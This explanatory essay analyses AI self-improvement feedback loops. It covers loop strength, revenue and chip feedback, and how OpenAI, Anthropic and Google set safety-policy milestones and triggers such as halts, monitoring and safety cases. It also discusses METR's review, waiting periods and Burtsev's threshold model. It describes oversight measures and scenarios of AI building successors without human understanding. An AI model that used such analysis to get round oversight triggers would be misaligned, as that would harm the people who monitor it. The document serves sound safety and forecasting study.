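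The Epoch Capabilities Index may not reveal such a split. Benchmarks need answers that someone can score, so the index probably tracks easily checked abilities better than others. Someone who sees index scores accelerate should also look at how well the same models do on work without a clear scoring rule.

Research is partly such work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents perform poorly at open-ended research, but leaves open whether self-improvement depends on that skill. If major advances require that skill, a narrow acceleration could use up the easier improvements and stall. But narrow progress might also spread. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers how to make models learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

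### Revenue and chips

All these calculations assume fixed compute, so they exclude the financial loop. Cunningham and colleagues include that loop in a larger model, in which the contributions from software and chip purchases add together.

An example with an invented figure for revenue shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a company's staff stays constant, and each index point its models gain increases its budget for chips by 5%. Otherwise the figures are those of the original calibration, with chips accounting for two-thirds of research effort. One extra point then leads to further points in three ways:

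| What the extra point does | Further points |
|---|---|
| Better models raise research effort by about 9%, which makes training more efficient | 0.56 |
| The company buys 5% more chips for training | 0.33 |
| The company buys 5% more chips for experiments and AI workers, which raises research effort by about 3% | 0.22 |

Each point leads to about 1.1 further points, so progress accelerates, but software alone provides only about half of the feedback. The budget has to rise by just over 4% per point for total feedback to exceed one.

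Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, that is about 8% per point, which looks like more than enough. But much of that growth might have come without better models, as more people learned to use the existing ones. A company also earns more partly because its model is better than its competitors', and none of them gains this advantage when they all improve at once. Most of the money AI companies spend has come from investors, so their budgets depend on expectations as well as sales.

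It is also much easier for one company to buy more chips than for every company to, because their combined demand would raise prices. New data centres take time to build, and some are never built. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. So the financial loop is probably slower than the software loop, even where it is stronger.

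More feedback loops appear when AI also works outside AI companies. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a whole economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and people can invest the extra output in more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

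In this model, growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks in every sector, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. At 8%, the economy's long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services, because returns to research have historically diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output goes to infinity within six years.

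These figures hold only if tasks that only people can do never hold up the rest. If they do, each additional AI worker adds less, and growth slows again. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but show that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also point out that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth. Epoch AI also criticizes models of this kind for tending to assume that society can use any amount of research effort at once. Even if technology greatly increases the supply of research effort, progress also depends on how quickly people learn to use it in parallel.

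In the invented example of the company that spends its revenue on chips, an outside observer might credit the whole acceleration to better software. But if the company could get no more chips, each point would lead to only 0.56 further points, and progress would start to slow.

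## Reading capability milestones in company policies and forecasts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a safety policy that says what the company will do when AI reaches certain milestones in AI research. Some milestones describe a skill, such as doing research better than any human scientist. Others describe how much of a company's research staff AI could replace, or how fast AI is improving. None of the milestones is a value of loop strength. A report that a company has crossed its self-improvement threshold can therefore mean different things depending on the company.

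Companies also change the wording of their policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was the fifth version that year. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the framework's "High" and "Critical" levels.

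### A superhuman researcher

OpenAI rates a model Critical for self-improvement if it is "capable of recursively self improving", which the company equates with fully automated AI research. Either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" (the leading indicator) or a fivefold speed-up that lasts for months (the lagging indicator) is enough.

The leading indicator describes only a skill. An agent could have it and still be too expensive to run in large numbers, or spend most of its time waiting for chips to test its ideas. OpenAI also gives no test for "superhuman". Claude already speeds up a small training program far more than a skilled researcher can in a day, but OpenAI presumably doesn't mean that. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on an online forum, points out that OpenAI should state a criterion if it means something beyond such narrow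 feats.

A superhuman agent could also work with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. If OpenAI achieves both, it will have reached its leading indicator for full automation while people still take part.

### Replacing the research staff

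Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning "within a factor of 5". Google has a similar level, called "ML R&D automation level 1". A model reaches it if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

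The tests treat cost differently, so AI that costs five times as much as the staff it could replace passes Anthropic's test and fails Google's. A company that spent its whole payroll on such AI would get a fifth of the work it gets from people, so research wouldn't speed up until the AI became cheaper. A company might pass Google's test with enough chips to replace any one of its teams but not all of them at once. Both tests are about what models could do, so a company can pass them without changing how it works.

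OpenAI's High level requires much less. The model's impact must be "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold measures how much labour AI adds, so a model can meet it while people still choose every problem and judge every result.

The levels also apply to individual models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level but Sol, released alongside it, did not. Loop strength is a property of a company's whole research process, so a weaker model's rating is little evidence of it if researchers are using the stronger model.

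Forecasters use such milestones to date their predictions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of them. One is an automated coder, which takes over a company's programming but not the rest of its research. Lifland (2026) describes two later ones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best people at AI research and fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work.

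The definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher combines a skill with a degree of automation, though a company could have the skill without that much automation. The Top-Expert-Dominating AI depends on broad abilities that may lag far behind those used in AI research, so a self-sustaining acceleration could start long before this milestone is reached.

### Doubling the pace, or multiplying it by five

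OpenAI's lagging indicator measures the speed of progress. AI has to cause a "generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and the pace must continue "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives the example of a generation that takes only four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

Much progress has already happened by the time this sign appears, since three months at five times the old pace bring 15 months' worth of progress and six months bring two and a half years' worth. OpenAI doesn't specify how many months it requires or how large a generation is. It also sets no limit on the growth of computing power, so part of a fivefold speed-up could come from new data centres.

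Anthropic's other way of meeting its threshold is the most detailed rate condition of the three companies. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its AI's overall capabilities are improving at double the earlier rate. There are two comparisons, and progress has to be twice as fast in both:

- The rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.
- The fastest rate it observed over at least three model generations before AI was contributing much.

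It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", and that the trend is "likely to lead to even greater acceleration". In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its wording on the doubled rate after readers pointed out that it was unclear.

A footnote gives the arithmetic, assuming that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple every year, so that effective compute rises ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' worth into one, an 81-fold rise. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is about 29 points a year instead of 14. If computing power still only triples, efficiency must rise 27-fold, which is three times its old growth rate in logarithmic terms.

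Anthropic excludes speed-ups that come from more staff or more chips, but only by considering what plausibly caused the doubling. Its condition doesn't require the company to hold either input constant. Because the condition uses the word "expect", a forecast can be enough to meet it. The new rate has no minimum duration, although the earlier rate must have lasted for three generations.

Google's "ML R&D acceleration level 1" is the vaguest milestone. A model reaches it once people have used the model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't define "substantially" or specify which historical period to compare against. Since the acceleration must already have happened, reaching this level gives no advance warning of it.

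Google explains why its own rate of progress can serve as evidence. When it tests whether a model could help with an attack, it has to allow for outsiders who may try much harder than its testers to get that help. But it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than Google to speed up AI research.

| Milestone | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Labour added by AI | Chips, duration, whether the help grows |
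| OpenAI, Critical: superhuman agent | Skill | Cost, chips, a test for "superhuman" |
| OpenAI, Critical: fivefold speed-up | Rate of progress | Growth in chips and staff, exact duration, whether the speed-up grows |
| Anthropic, full substitution | Degree of automation | Chips, whether the company uses the AI this way |
| Anthropic, doubled progress | Rate of progress, with AI as a plausible cause | Fixed inputs, minimum duration |
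| Google, acceleration | Rate of progress, caused by AI | Size, baseline period, duration, growth in chips |
| Google, automation | Degree of automation | Whether there are chips to replace every team |
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | Automation of programming | The rest of research |
| AI Futures Project, Superhuman AI Researcher | Skill and degree of automation | Chips, rate of progress |

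Only Anthropic's condition on doubled progress mentions whether the speed-up will keep growing, which is what a claim of self-sustaining acceleration is about.

### From a milestone to a speed-up multiplier

To predict what follows a milestone, forecasters need to know how much faster research will go. They usually estimate first how much research labour the AI adds, then how much that labour speeds up software improvements, and finally how much those improvements speed up AI progress as a whole.

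The steps also work backwards. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) started with AI progress at twice its old pace and asked how much AI must be helping the researchers. Part of that progress comes from computing power, so if computing power is growing at the same rate as before, software must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra estimated that it is improving two to three times as fast. If software used to contribute exactly half of all progress, the figure would be three.

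Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, and combined them in a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed exponent and multiplies the results. With both exponents set to one half, four times as much labour makes software progress twice as fast, and nine times as much makes it three times as fast. Doubling overall progress therefore requires four to nine times as much labour.

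The same method gives a multiplier for each company's threshold, assuming software contributed half of earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For OpenAI's High level, the calculation starts with labour, counting each assistant as one more researcher.

| Milestone | Research labour | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
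| Anthropic, doubled progress | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| OpenAI, fivefold speed-up | 81 times | 9 times | 5 times |

On these assumptions, OpenAI's lagging indicator requires nine times as much research labour as Anthropic's condition. But the labour figures depend heavily on labour's exponent. If it is one third instead of one half, the 9 becomes 27 and the 81 becomes 729. A Cobb-Douglas function also implies that extra labour always helps. But if chips limit research as Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests, extra labour may never be enough to make progress five times as fast.

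The required help also grows over time, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose efficiency grew at a steady rate while research effort tripled every year. To keep efficiency growing twice as fast, effort would have to grow ninefold a year. If the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labour has to make up the difference alone, and with an exponent of one half it must grow by an additional factor of nine a year, or three in six months. To double its software progress, a company would therefore need four times as much labour at first and 12 times as much half a year later. To triple it, the company would need nine times as much at first and 81 times as much half a year later.

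Cotra makes the same adjustment more loosely and arrives at about ten times, with wide uncertainty, which is close to the lower of these two results. Cotra adds that ten times as much labour is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passes. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

Milestones of full automation are even harder to convert, because they don't specify how many copies of the AI will run or how fast. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has 30 AI systems per researcher, working at 30 times the speed. If that counts as 900 times the labour, Cotra's formula makes software progress 30 times as fast, while Davidson and Houlden's own median was 8 times. Forecasters who agree on when full automation will arrive can therefore disagree almost fourfold about how much it will speed up software progress.

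### Milestones as triggers for safeguards

A company can test a model's skills before using it for research. It can estimate loop strength only from research already done, and even then the estimate may be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2. Safeguards take time to build, so a rough early sign can be more useful than an exact late one. For this reason, OpenAI placed its High level well below Critical, and it wants to have made significant progress on safety research and security by the time a model reaches High. Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach one of the company's levels before the next full assessment.

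For some dangers, a model's skill is also the right thing to measure. If someone steals a model that can do all of a company's AI research, the thief will have different chips and staff, so the loop strength at the company that built it hardly matters. Google reasons this way about its automation level. It recommends security level 4, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, because anyone with enough computing power could use such a model to reach much greater capabilities quickly. It recommends only level 3 for its acceleration level, because it expects a speed-up to come from whole systems of models built into a company's work, which a thief wouldn't get by copying one model.

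The companies' commitments differ greatly. OpenAI promises to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of its research levels or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It doesn't require one before developing the model further. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development, have AI search them for problems, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. Its policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models even from a company's own chief executive, but Anthropic doesn't commit to adopting them alone.

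OpenAI's response to a cybersecurity threshold shows how such a trigger can work. On August 7, 2026, the company determined that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, a level at which the framework also calls for a halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, kept many experiments paused until they met stricter security rules, and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had confirmed the rating. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it covers, so such safeguards can slow research when the supply of chips is fixed.

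But OpenAI slowed its work without stopping all of it, and in November it released two models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity. Its rule allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. The forum critique objects that the framework never defines safeguards that meet the Critical standard. It also points out that outside groups had tested GPT-5.5, an earlier model, for biological and cybersecurity risks, but nobody outside OpenAI had tested it for self-improvement.

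### Passing a milestone with feedback below one

A company can meet even a rate threshold without a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose its staff and chips keep growing as they always have, and that better algorithms and more computing power are interchangeable. At a loop strength of 0.5, each unit of progress that this growth produces leads to half a unit more, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. AI progress gradually rises to twice its old pace and stays there. In general:

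eventual pace ÷ old pace = 1 ÷ (1 − loop strength)

At a loop strength of 0.8, the eventual pace is five times the old one, enough to meet OpenAI's lagging indicator. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 gives about 2.3 times the old pace, enough to double progress, but they concluded from the same estimate that AI was not in a self-sustaining acceleration. If the company's staff and chips stopped growing, its progress would slow.

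Only Anthropic's threshold has wording that could exclude a speedup that levels off at twice the old pace, since it requires that the trend is likely to bring even greater acceleration. That is hard to judge in time, because while the pace is still climbing toward twice its old level, it looks much like the start of an acceleration that won't stop.

### Accelerating before any milestone

The opposite error is to miss progress that is already accelerating on its own because the test requires a doubled pace. With a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips, an r of 1 and an s of 1.1, a company has a loop strength of 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the company needs ten doublings, or about seven and a half years, to reach twice its starting pace. By then its efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

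Milestones based on full automation can miss large effects that come earlier. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate AI research before fully automating it. This acceleration could contribute to the same dangers. If AI makes researchers five times as productive, risky new abilities may arrive faster than the company can prepare for them, even if its models can't replace a single team.

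METR also thought the evidence was weak. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and one missing answer was counted as a "no". METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, along with other evidence that might show a change earlier.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports in the months after release that the model had automated an important field of research. That evidence is stronger against full automation than against partial acceleration, which might not be visible from outside the company.

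### A speed limit that needs no verdict on automation

In passages that Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This rule doesn't depend on deciding when AI research has become automated. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from AI writing code for filtering training data to models building their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

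Someone would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable, but that is easier to test than whether AI could replace a whole research staff. The rule lengthens generation time, the delay between rounds of improvement. It would slow an acceleration but not necessarily end it, because it doesn't make ideas harder to find or AI less helpful.

The AI Futures Project has modelled how much the waiting period would delay its own milestones. If the period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two months later, and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI about three and a half to five months later. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day period, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it stayed in place throughout. These estimates are medians of wide distributions.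 Lifland considers the 60-to-90-day period a good first step but far too short, because the AI Futures Project believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years.

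## Whether a capability threshold can exist

Anyone who ties self-improvement to a milestone assumes that research starts to accelerate on its own at some level of AI ability. Whether such a level exists depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of the research AI can do. For some plausible values of these two factors, there is no such level.

### Where the threshold lies

In Jones's equation, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency lowers the growth rate of efficiency by β percent, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The same rise increases research effort by s percent, which pushes the growth rate up by λ × s percent. The growth rate therefore climbs if λ × s is larger than β. Dividing both sides by β, and writing r for λ ÷ β, gives:

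r × s > 1, or equivalently s > 1 ÷ r

Suppose that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of AI work and does nothing else for research. Then s equals AI's share of research effort and can't be larger than one, so a threshold exists only if r is above one. To reach it, AI has to account for 83% of research effort if r is 1.2, and 50% if r is 2. If r is 0.8, AI would have to account for 125%, which is impossible, so growth slows down however much of the work AI takes over. Published central estimates of r range from 0.83 to 1.89, so they don't settle whether a threshold exists.

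For this calculation, r has to be the return to all research inputs together, because s describes how their total responds. Calculating r from staff numbers alone attributes progress that came from new chips to the staff. In Tadepalli's figures, counting computing power for experiments lowers r from 1.07 to 0.8. The threshold is 93% of research effort if r is 1.07, but there is no threshold if r is 0.8.

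The upper limit of one on s is also an assumption. More efficient training can make AI workers better at research as well as more numerous, and s could then exceed one. A company with an r of 0.8 would cross the threshold at an s of 1.25. Davidson and Houlden allowed for better workers by raising r instead, and with that approach, raising s for the same effect would count it twice.

Experiments, by contrast, limit s. Suppose they have a 30% weight in research, meaning that 1% more computing power for experiments raises research effort by 0.3%. If the company's chips are fixed and better software doesn't reduce the computing power that useful experiments need, this part of research effort doesn't grow, so s can't exceed 0.7 even with full automation.

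| r | s needed | Highest possible loop strength with experiments at 30% | Share of the other 70% that AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.56 | Out of reach |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | Out of reach |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 48% |

With all the other work automated, each doubling of efficiency at this company takes less time than the one before only if r is above 1.43. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 10% longer than the one before, so an r of 1.2 is never enough. At an r of 2, each takes about 13% less time.

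### One model at two companies

So far the threshold is a value of s, which describes a company's research process. It corresponds to a level of AI capability only if companies with equally capable models have the same s, and their values may differ.

Suppose two companies use the same model, which can do 80% of the work other than experiments, and that r is 2 at both. Experiments carry 30% of the weight at the first company, so its s is 0.56 and its loop strength is 1.12. The second works on very large training runs, where experiments carry 60%, so its s is 0.32 and its loop strength is 0.64. The same model therefore puts the first company above the threshold and the second below it. A better model wouldn't raise the second company above the threshold, because even full automation of the work other than experiments would raise its s only to 0.4 and its loop strength to 0.8.

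Different mixes of skills can also bring a company to the same point. Suppose programming carries 30% of the weight, running and analysing experiments 25%, research judgement (choosing what to study) 15%, and computing power for experiments the remaining 30%. With an r of 2, AI has to supply 50%. One system might reach that by doing all the programming and four-fifths of the experimental work. Another might reach it by choosing every research direction and doing all the experimental work, but only a third of the programming. A milestone defined by research judgement would miss the first system, and one defined by programming would miss the second.

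### The last human task

These percentages assume that each kind of work keeps the same weight no matter how much of it is done. That is doubtful when one task can't replace another. For example, a thousand extra programs are of little use to a company if one person still has to decide which results to believe.

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones built a model of research around this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They drew on William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones expand. Growth then depends less and less on what people have become good at producing, and more on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

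In this model, research consists of many tasks, each done by people or machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another. When a company automates 90% of the tasks, its researchers move to the remaining 10%, and each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold, no matter how many AI workers the company adds. With an elasticity of one half, which allows some substitution, the limit is a hundredfold.

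A hundredfold rise would be enormous, but it happens only once. Unless the company automates more tasks, its growth eventually returns to the rate it would have had anyway.

The approach to this limit shows up as a falling s. Take the case with an elasticity of one half and 90% of tasks automated, and start where AI and people put the same amount of work into each task. If r is 2, loop strength changes as follows when AI work becomes more plentiful:

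| AI work, relative to the start | s | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 18 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Progress accelerates until AI work has grown ninefold, and then it slows. The company has fallen back below the threshold, although its AI hasn't become worse at anything. With an r of 1.2, the slowdown starts before AI work has doubled. If AI did every task, s would stay at one however much AI work there was. Lasting acceleration may therefore require full automation, even though temporary acceleration does not.

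People's incentives could make the limit tighter. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues consider innovations with one step that machines can do and another that needs people. If AI makes the first step very fast, newer innovations replace each one so soon that paying people to finish it earns almost nothing. Companies then stop paying, and growth tapers off. This effect depends on competition, so it would matter less to a company that was far ahead.

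### Whether tasks can replace one another

How special the last task is depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for research as a whole. Aghion and colleagues consider a value below one the natural case. If it were above one, people would not be essential to research, and accumulating machines would lead to explosive growth even without AI.

That argument is reasonable for the economy over the long run but weaker for a single company over a few years, because some tasks that look essential may have substitutes. Anthropic's April experiment suggested that many cheap attempts can partly replace good judgement when results can be scored reliably.

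At an elasticity of exactly one, weights stay constant and a threshold can lie well below full automation. Aghion and colleagues give an example for a whole economy in which people invest part of their output in more machines. Growth becomes explosive if:

[σ ÷ (1 − automated share of production)] × [automated share of research ÷ (1 − φ)] > 1

Here σ measures how strongly new ideas raise output. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the next one, and is positive if they help and negative if they have mainly used up the easy ideas. Suppose that σ is 1 and that AI automates the same share of tasks in production and research. To reach the threshold, AI must automate more than a third of the tasks if φ is one half, and more than three-quarters if φ is −2. The assumption about how quickly ideas run out can therefore more than double the threshold without any change in the AI. These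 figures assume that people can buy more machines, so they don't apply to a company with a fixed number of chips.

Even when tasks can't replace one another, AI may take over new ones fast enough to overcome the bottleneck, as in the model by Davidson and colleagues. In the example with an elasticity of one half, holding s at 0.9 requires people's share of the tasks to fall from 10% to about 7% when AI work first doubles, to about 5% at the second doubling and to about 2% by the fifth. If efficiency doubles at ever shorter intervals, AI has to take over the remaining tasks ever faster.

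A steady rate of automation has a milder effect. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year while the number of researchers stays the same. The researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so what they achieve together grows at a constant percentage rate, and so does technology. That growth rate stays constant even as people's share of the tasks approaches zero.

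### When full automation is not enough

Even if AI did every task, r would still have to be above one. In Aghion and colleagues' simplest model of fully automated research, the corresponding condition is that φ is above zero. They give two reasons why ideas get harder to find, and only the second would necessarily apply to AI. The first is that people need longer and longer to learn what others have already discovered, whereas an AI system might absorb far more of it. The second is that the easier ideas may already have been found, which would leave only harder ones for AI too.

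This affects how to interpret estimates of r from human research. If much of the past slowdown came from the time people spend learning, r could be higher for AI than the historical estimate. If it came from easy ideas running out, r would stay the same or fall further.

Other inputs can slow a fully automated process just as a human task can slow a partly automated one. According to Aghion and colleagues, computing speed has risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face physical limits. Economic growth has not accelerated in that time. At an AI company with a fixed supply of chips, the input that is hard to improve could be experiments or the training run itself.

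Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once algorithmic efficiency equals the computing power available for training. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power. Raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles the model's effective compute, but raising it from 100 to 200 adds nothing. Even if fully automated research kept discovering better algorithms for years, the company's models would not improve until it bought more chips. Real algorithmic improvements are unlikely to stop helping so suddenly.

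### Burtsev's model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, approaches the question from the theory of stability and concludes that no particular level of intelligence marks the change. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, measures capability by how cheaply AI completes a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps are equal percentage cuts in cost. The model compares three quantities:

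- The gain, a, is how much a small step in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system.
- Frontier hardening, σ, is how much the same step reduces the productivity of further research by using up easier improvements. (It is unrelated to the σ in Aghion and colleagues' example.)

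Together they give a reproduction number:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Suppose that a step in capability would make later research 3% more productive, but only two-thirds of that gain survives, leaving 2%. R is then 2/1.6 = 1.25 if the step also makes further progress 1.6% harder, and 2/2.5 = 0.8 if it makes progress 2.5% harder. When capability means the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency and Jones's equation holds, R equals loop strength, r × s.

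Operational closure is distinct from whether people take part. A company with many people can have high closure if they check AI's contributions quickly and use the good ones, while an autonomous system has low closure if most of its output fails evaluation.

R determines what happens when one of two identical companies happens to make a small discovery first. That company's lead grows if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one. Extra staff or chips make both companies faster, but in the basic model they don't change R, because they speed up the depletion of ideas as much as the feedback. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that R is above one.

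### How delay limits the speed

As research gets very fast, generation time becomes the main limit, and a lead can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the lead grows by no more than 44% a year, even with unlimited staff. With a one-month cycle, it could grow almost ninefold in a year.

Delay doesn't affect whether R is above one. A company with long training runs could be past the threshold and still be hard to tell apart from one below it.

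### Crossing the threshold and coming back

Burtsev calculated several scenarios on a scale where current capability is 0 and the limit of current methods is 1. Two illustrative markers stand for artificial general intelligence, at 0.50, and superintelligence, at 0.80. Difficulty rises without limit as capability approaches 1, while operational closure climbs from 50% towards 100%. In these scenarios:

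R = a × χ × (1 − capability) ÷ 2

Only the gain, a, differs between them.

| Gain | R at 0 | R at 0.20 | R at 0.50 | Where R is above one | Years from 0.50 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nowhere | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 | Nowhere | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.74 | From 0.11 to 0.30 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 | From the start to 0.67 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | From the start to 0.87 | 0.45 |

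With a gain of 3, R first rises because more of each improvement reaches the next system. It passes one at a capability of 0.11, peaks near 0.20, and falls below one again at 0.30, well before the marker for general intelligence. By then rising difficulty has overtaken the feedback, and at a capability of 0.50 R is close to its starting value. There is no threshold at any capability with a gain of 0.5, and R is already above one on the first day with a gain of 6, so no threshold remains to be crossed.

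In the scenario with a gain of 3, an observer would probably miss the crossing because progress would look almost like a straight line. R stays above one for about five years, but the pace of progress rises by less than 2% over that whole period, ignoring the half-year delay that Burtsev assumed.

Feedback below one can still speed up progress substantially. In the same scenario, the stretch from 0.50 to 0.80 takes 12 years instead of 72, even though R has fallen below one before it begins. The earlier improvements keep making research more productive even though each new one adds less than the last.

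None of these durations is a forecast. Burtsev set the pace without feedback so that general intelligence would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and chose the other values to illustrate different outcomes. No data yet establish the gain, closure or the rise in difficulty. Within each scenario, capability does determine R, so someone who knew that the gain was 3 could place the crossing at a capability of 0.11. But the crossing moves or disappears when the gain changes, so a milestone is hard to set without knowing the gain.

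The threshold also moves when research changes direction. Suppose the company with a gain of 3 has reached a capability of 0.50, where R is 0.74, and someone invents a method that raises the limit from 1 to 1.5. The next steps become half as hard, and R doubles to about 1.5, even though the company's AI is no more capable than before. As the new opportunities run out, R falls again, so there could be several periods of acceleration.

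A shortage of chips can also hold back progress by limiting which systems a company can run. Burtsev assumes that running a system at the second marker takes a hundred times as much computing power as running one at the first. If a company has twice the power it needs at the first marker and its supply grows by a factor of e every four years, it will take almost 16 years to reach the second, instead of the 12 that software alone would take. Burtsev treats this limit on deployment as separate from R, but the two are hard to separate in practice, because a system the company can't run can't do research either.

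### Several laboratories together

Even a correct threshold for one company could be wrong for the industry, because companies read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements of the same size at that company and 0.4 at the other. Feedback within each company is below one, but each improvement leads to 1.1 further improvements in total, so the two together accelerate.

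The two companies raise the feedback that sustains progress only if each learns from the other. If the second learns from the first but the first learns nothing from the second, that feedback remains 0.7. A developer that trains small models on the outputs of a larger one may catch up quickly, but it adds to the shared feedback only if its own discoveries help the larger model's developer.

Burtsev compares three invented networks. The closed network has three laboratories that share little, and only the leader's own feedback is as high as one. The open network has three laboratories that share a lot, though each one's own feedback is below one. The open network takes 2.8 years to get from the first marker to the second and the closed one takes 6.1, although Burtsev gave the open network 20% less research effort. The third network, made up of competing countries, has 20% more research effort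 than the closed one, shares less than the open one and has a delay of a year. It reaches the first marker soonest but takes 4.5 years to get from there to the second.

Burtsev chose the strength of the links by hand, so this comparison can't establish that openness speeds up real AI research. It does show a weakness of company-level milestones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each assess their own models and pace, and all three could correctly report feedback below one while feedback across the whole field was above one.

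### The case for a single milestone

People who expect one decisive milestone can also use the argument about the last human task to support their view. If tasks can't easily replace one another and AI workers are very plentiful, almost all of the change in s happens just before full automation. An automated AI researcher would then mark the threshold quite accurately, even if nobody knew r.

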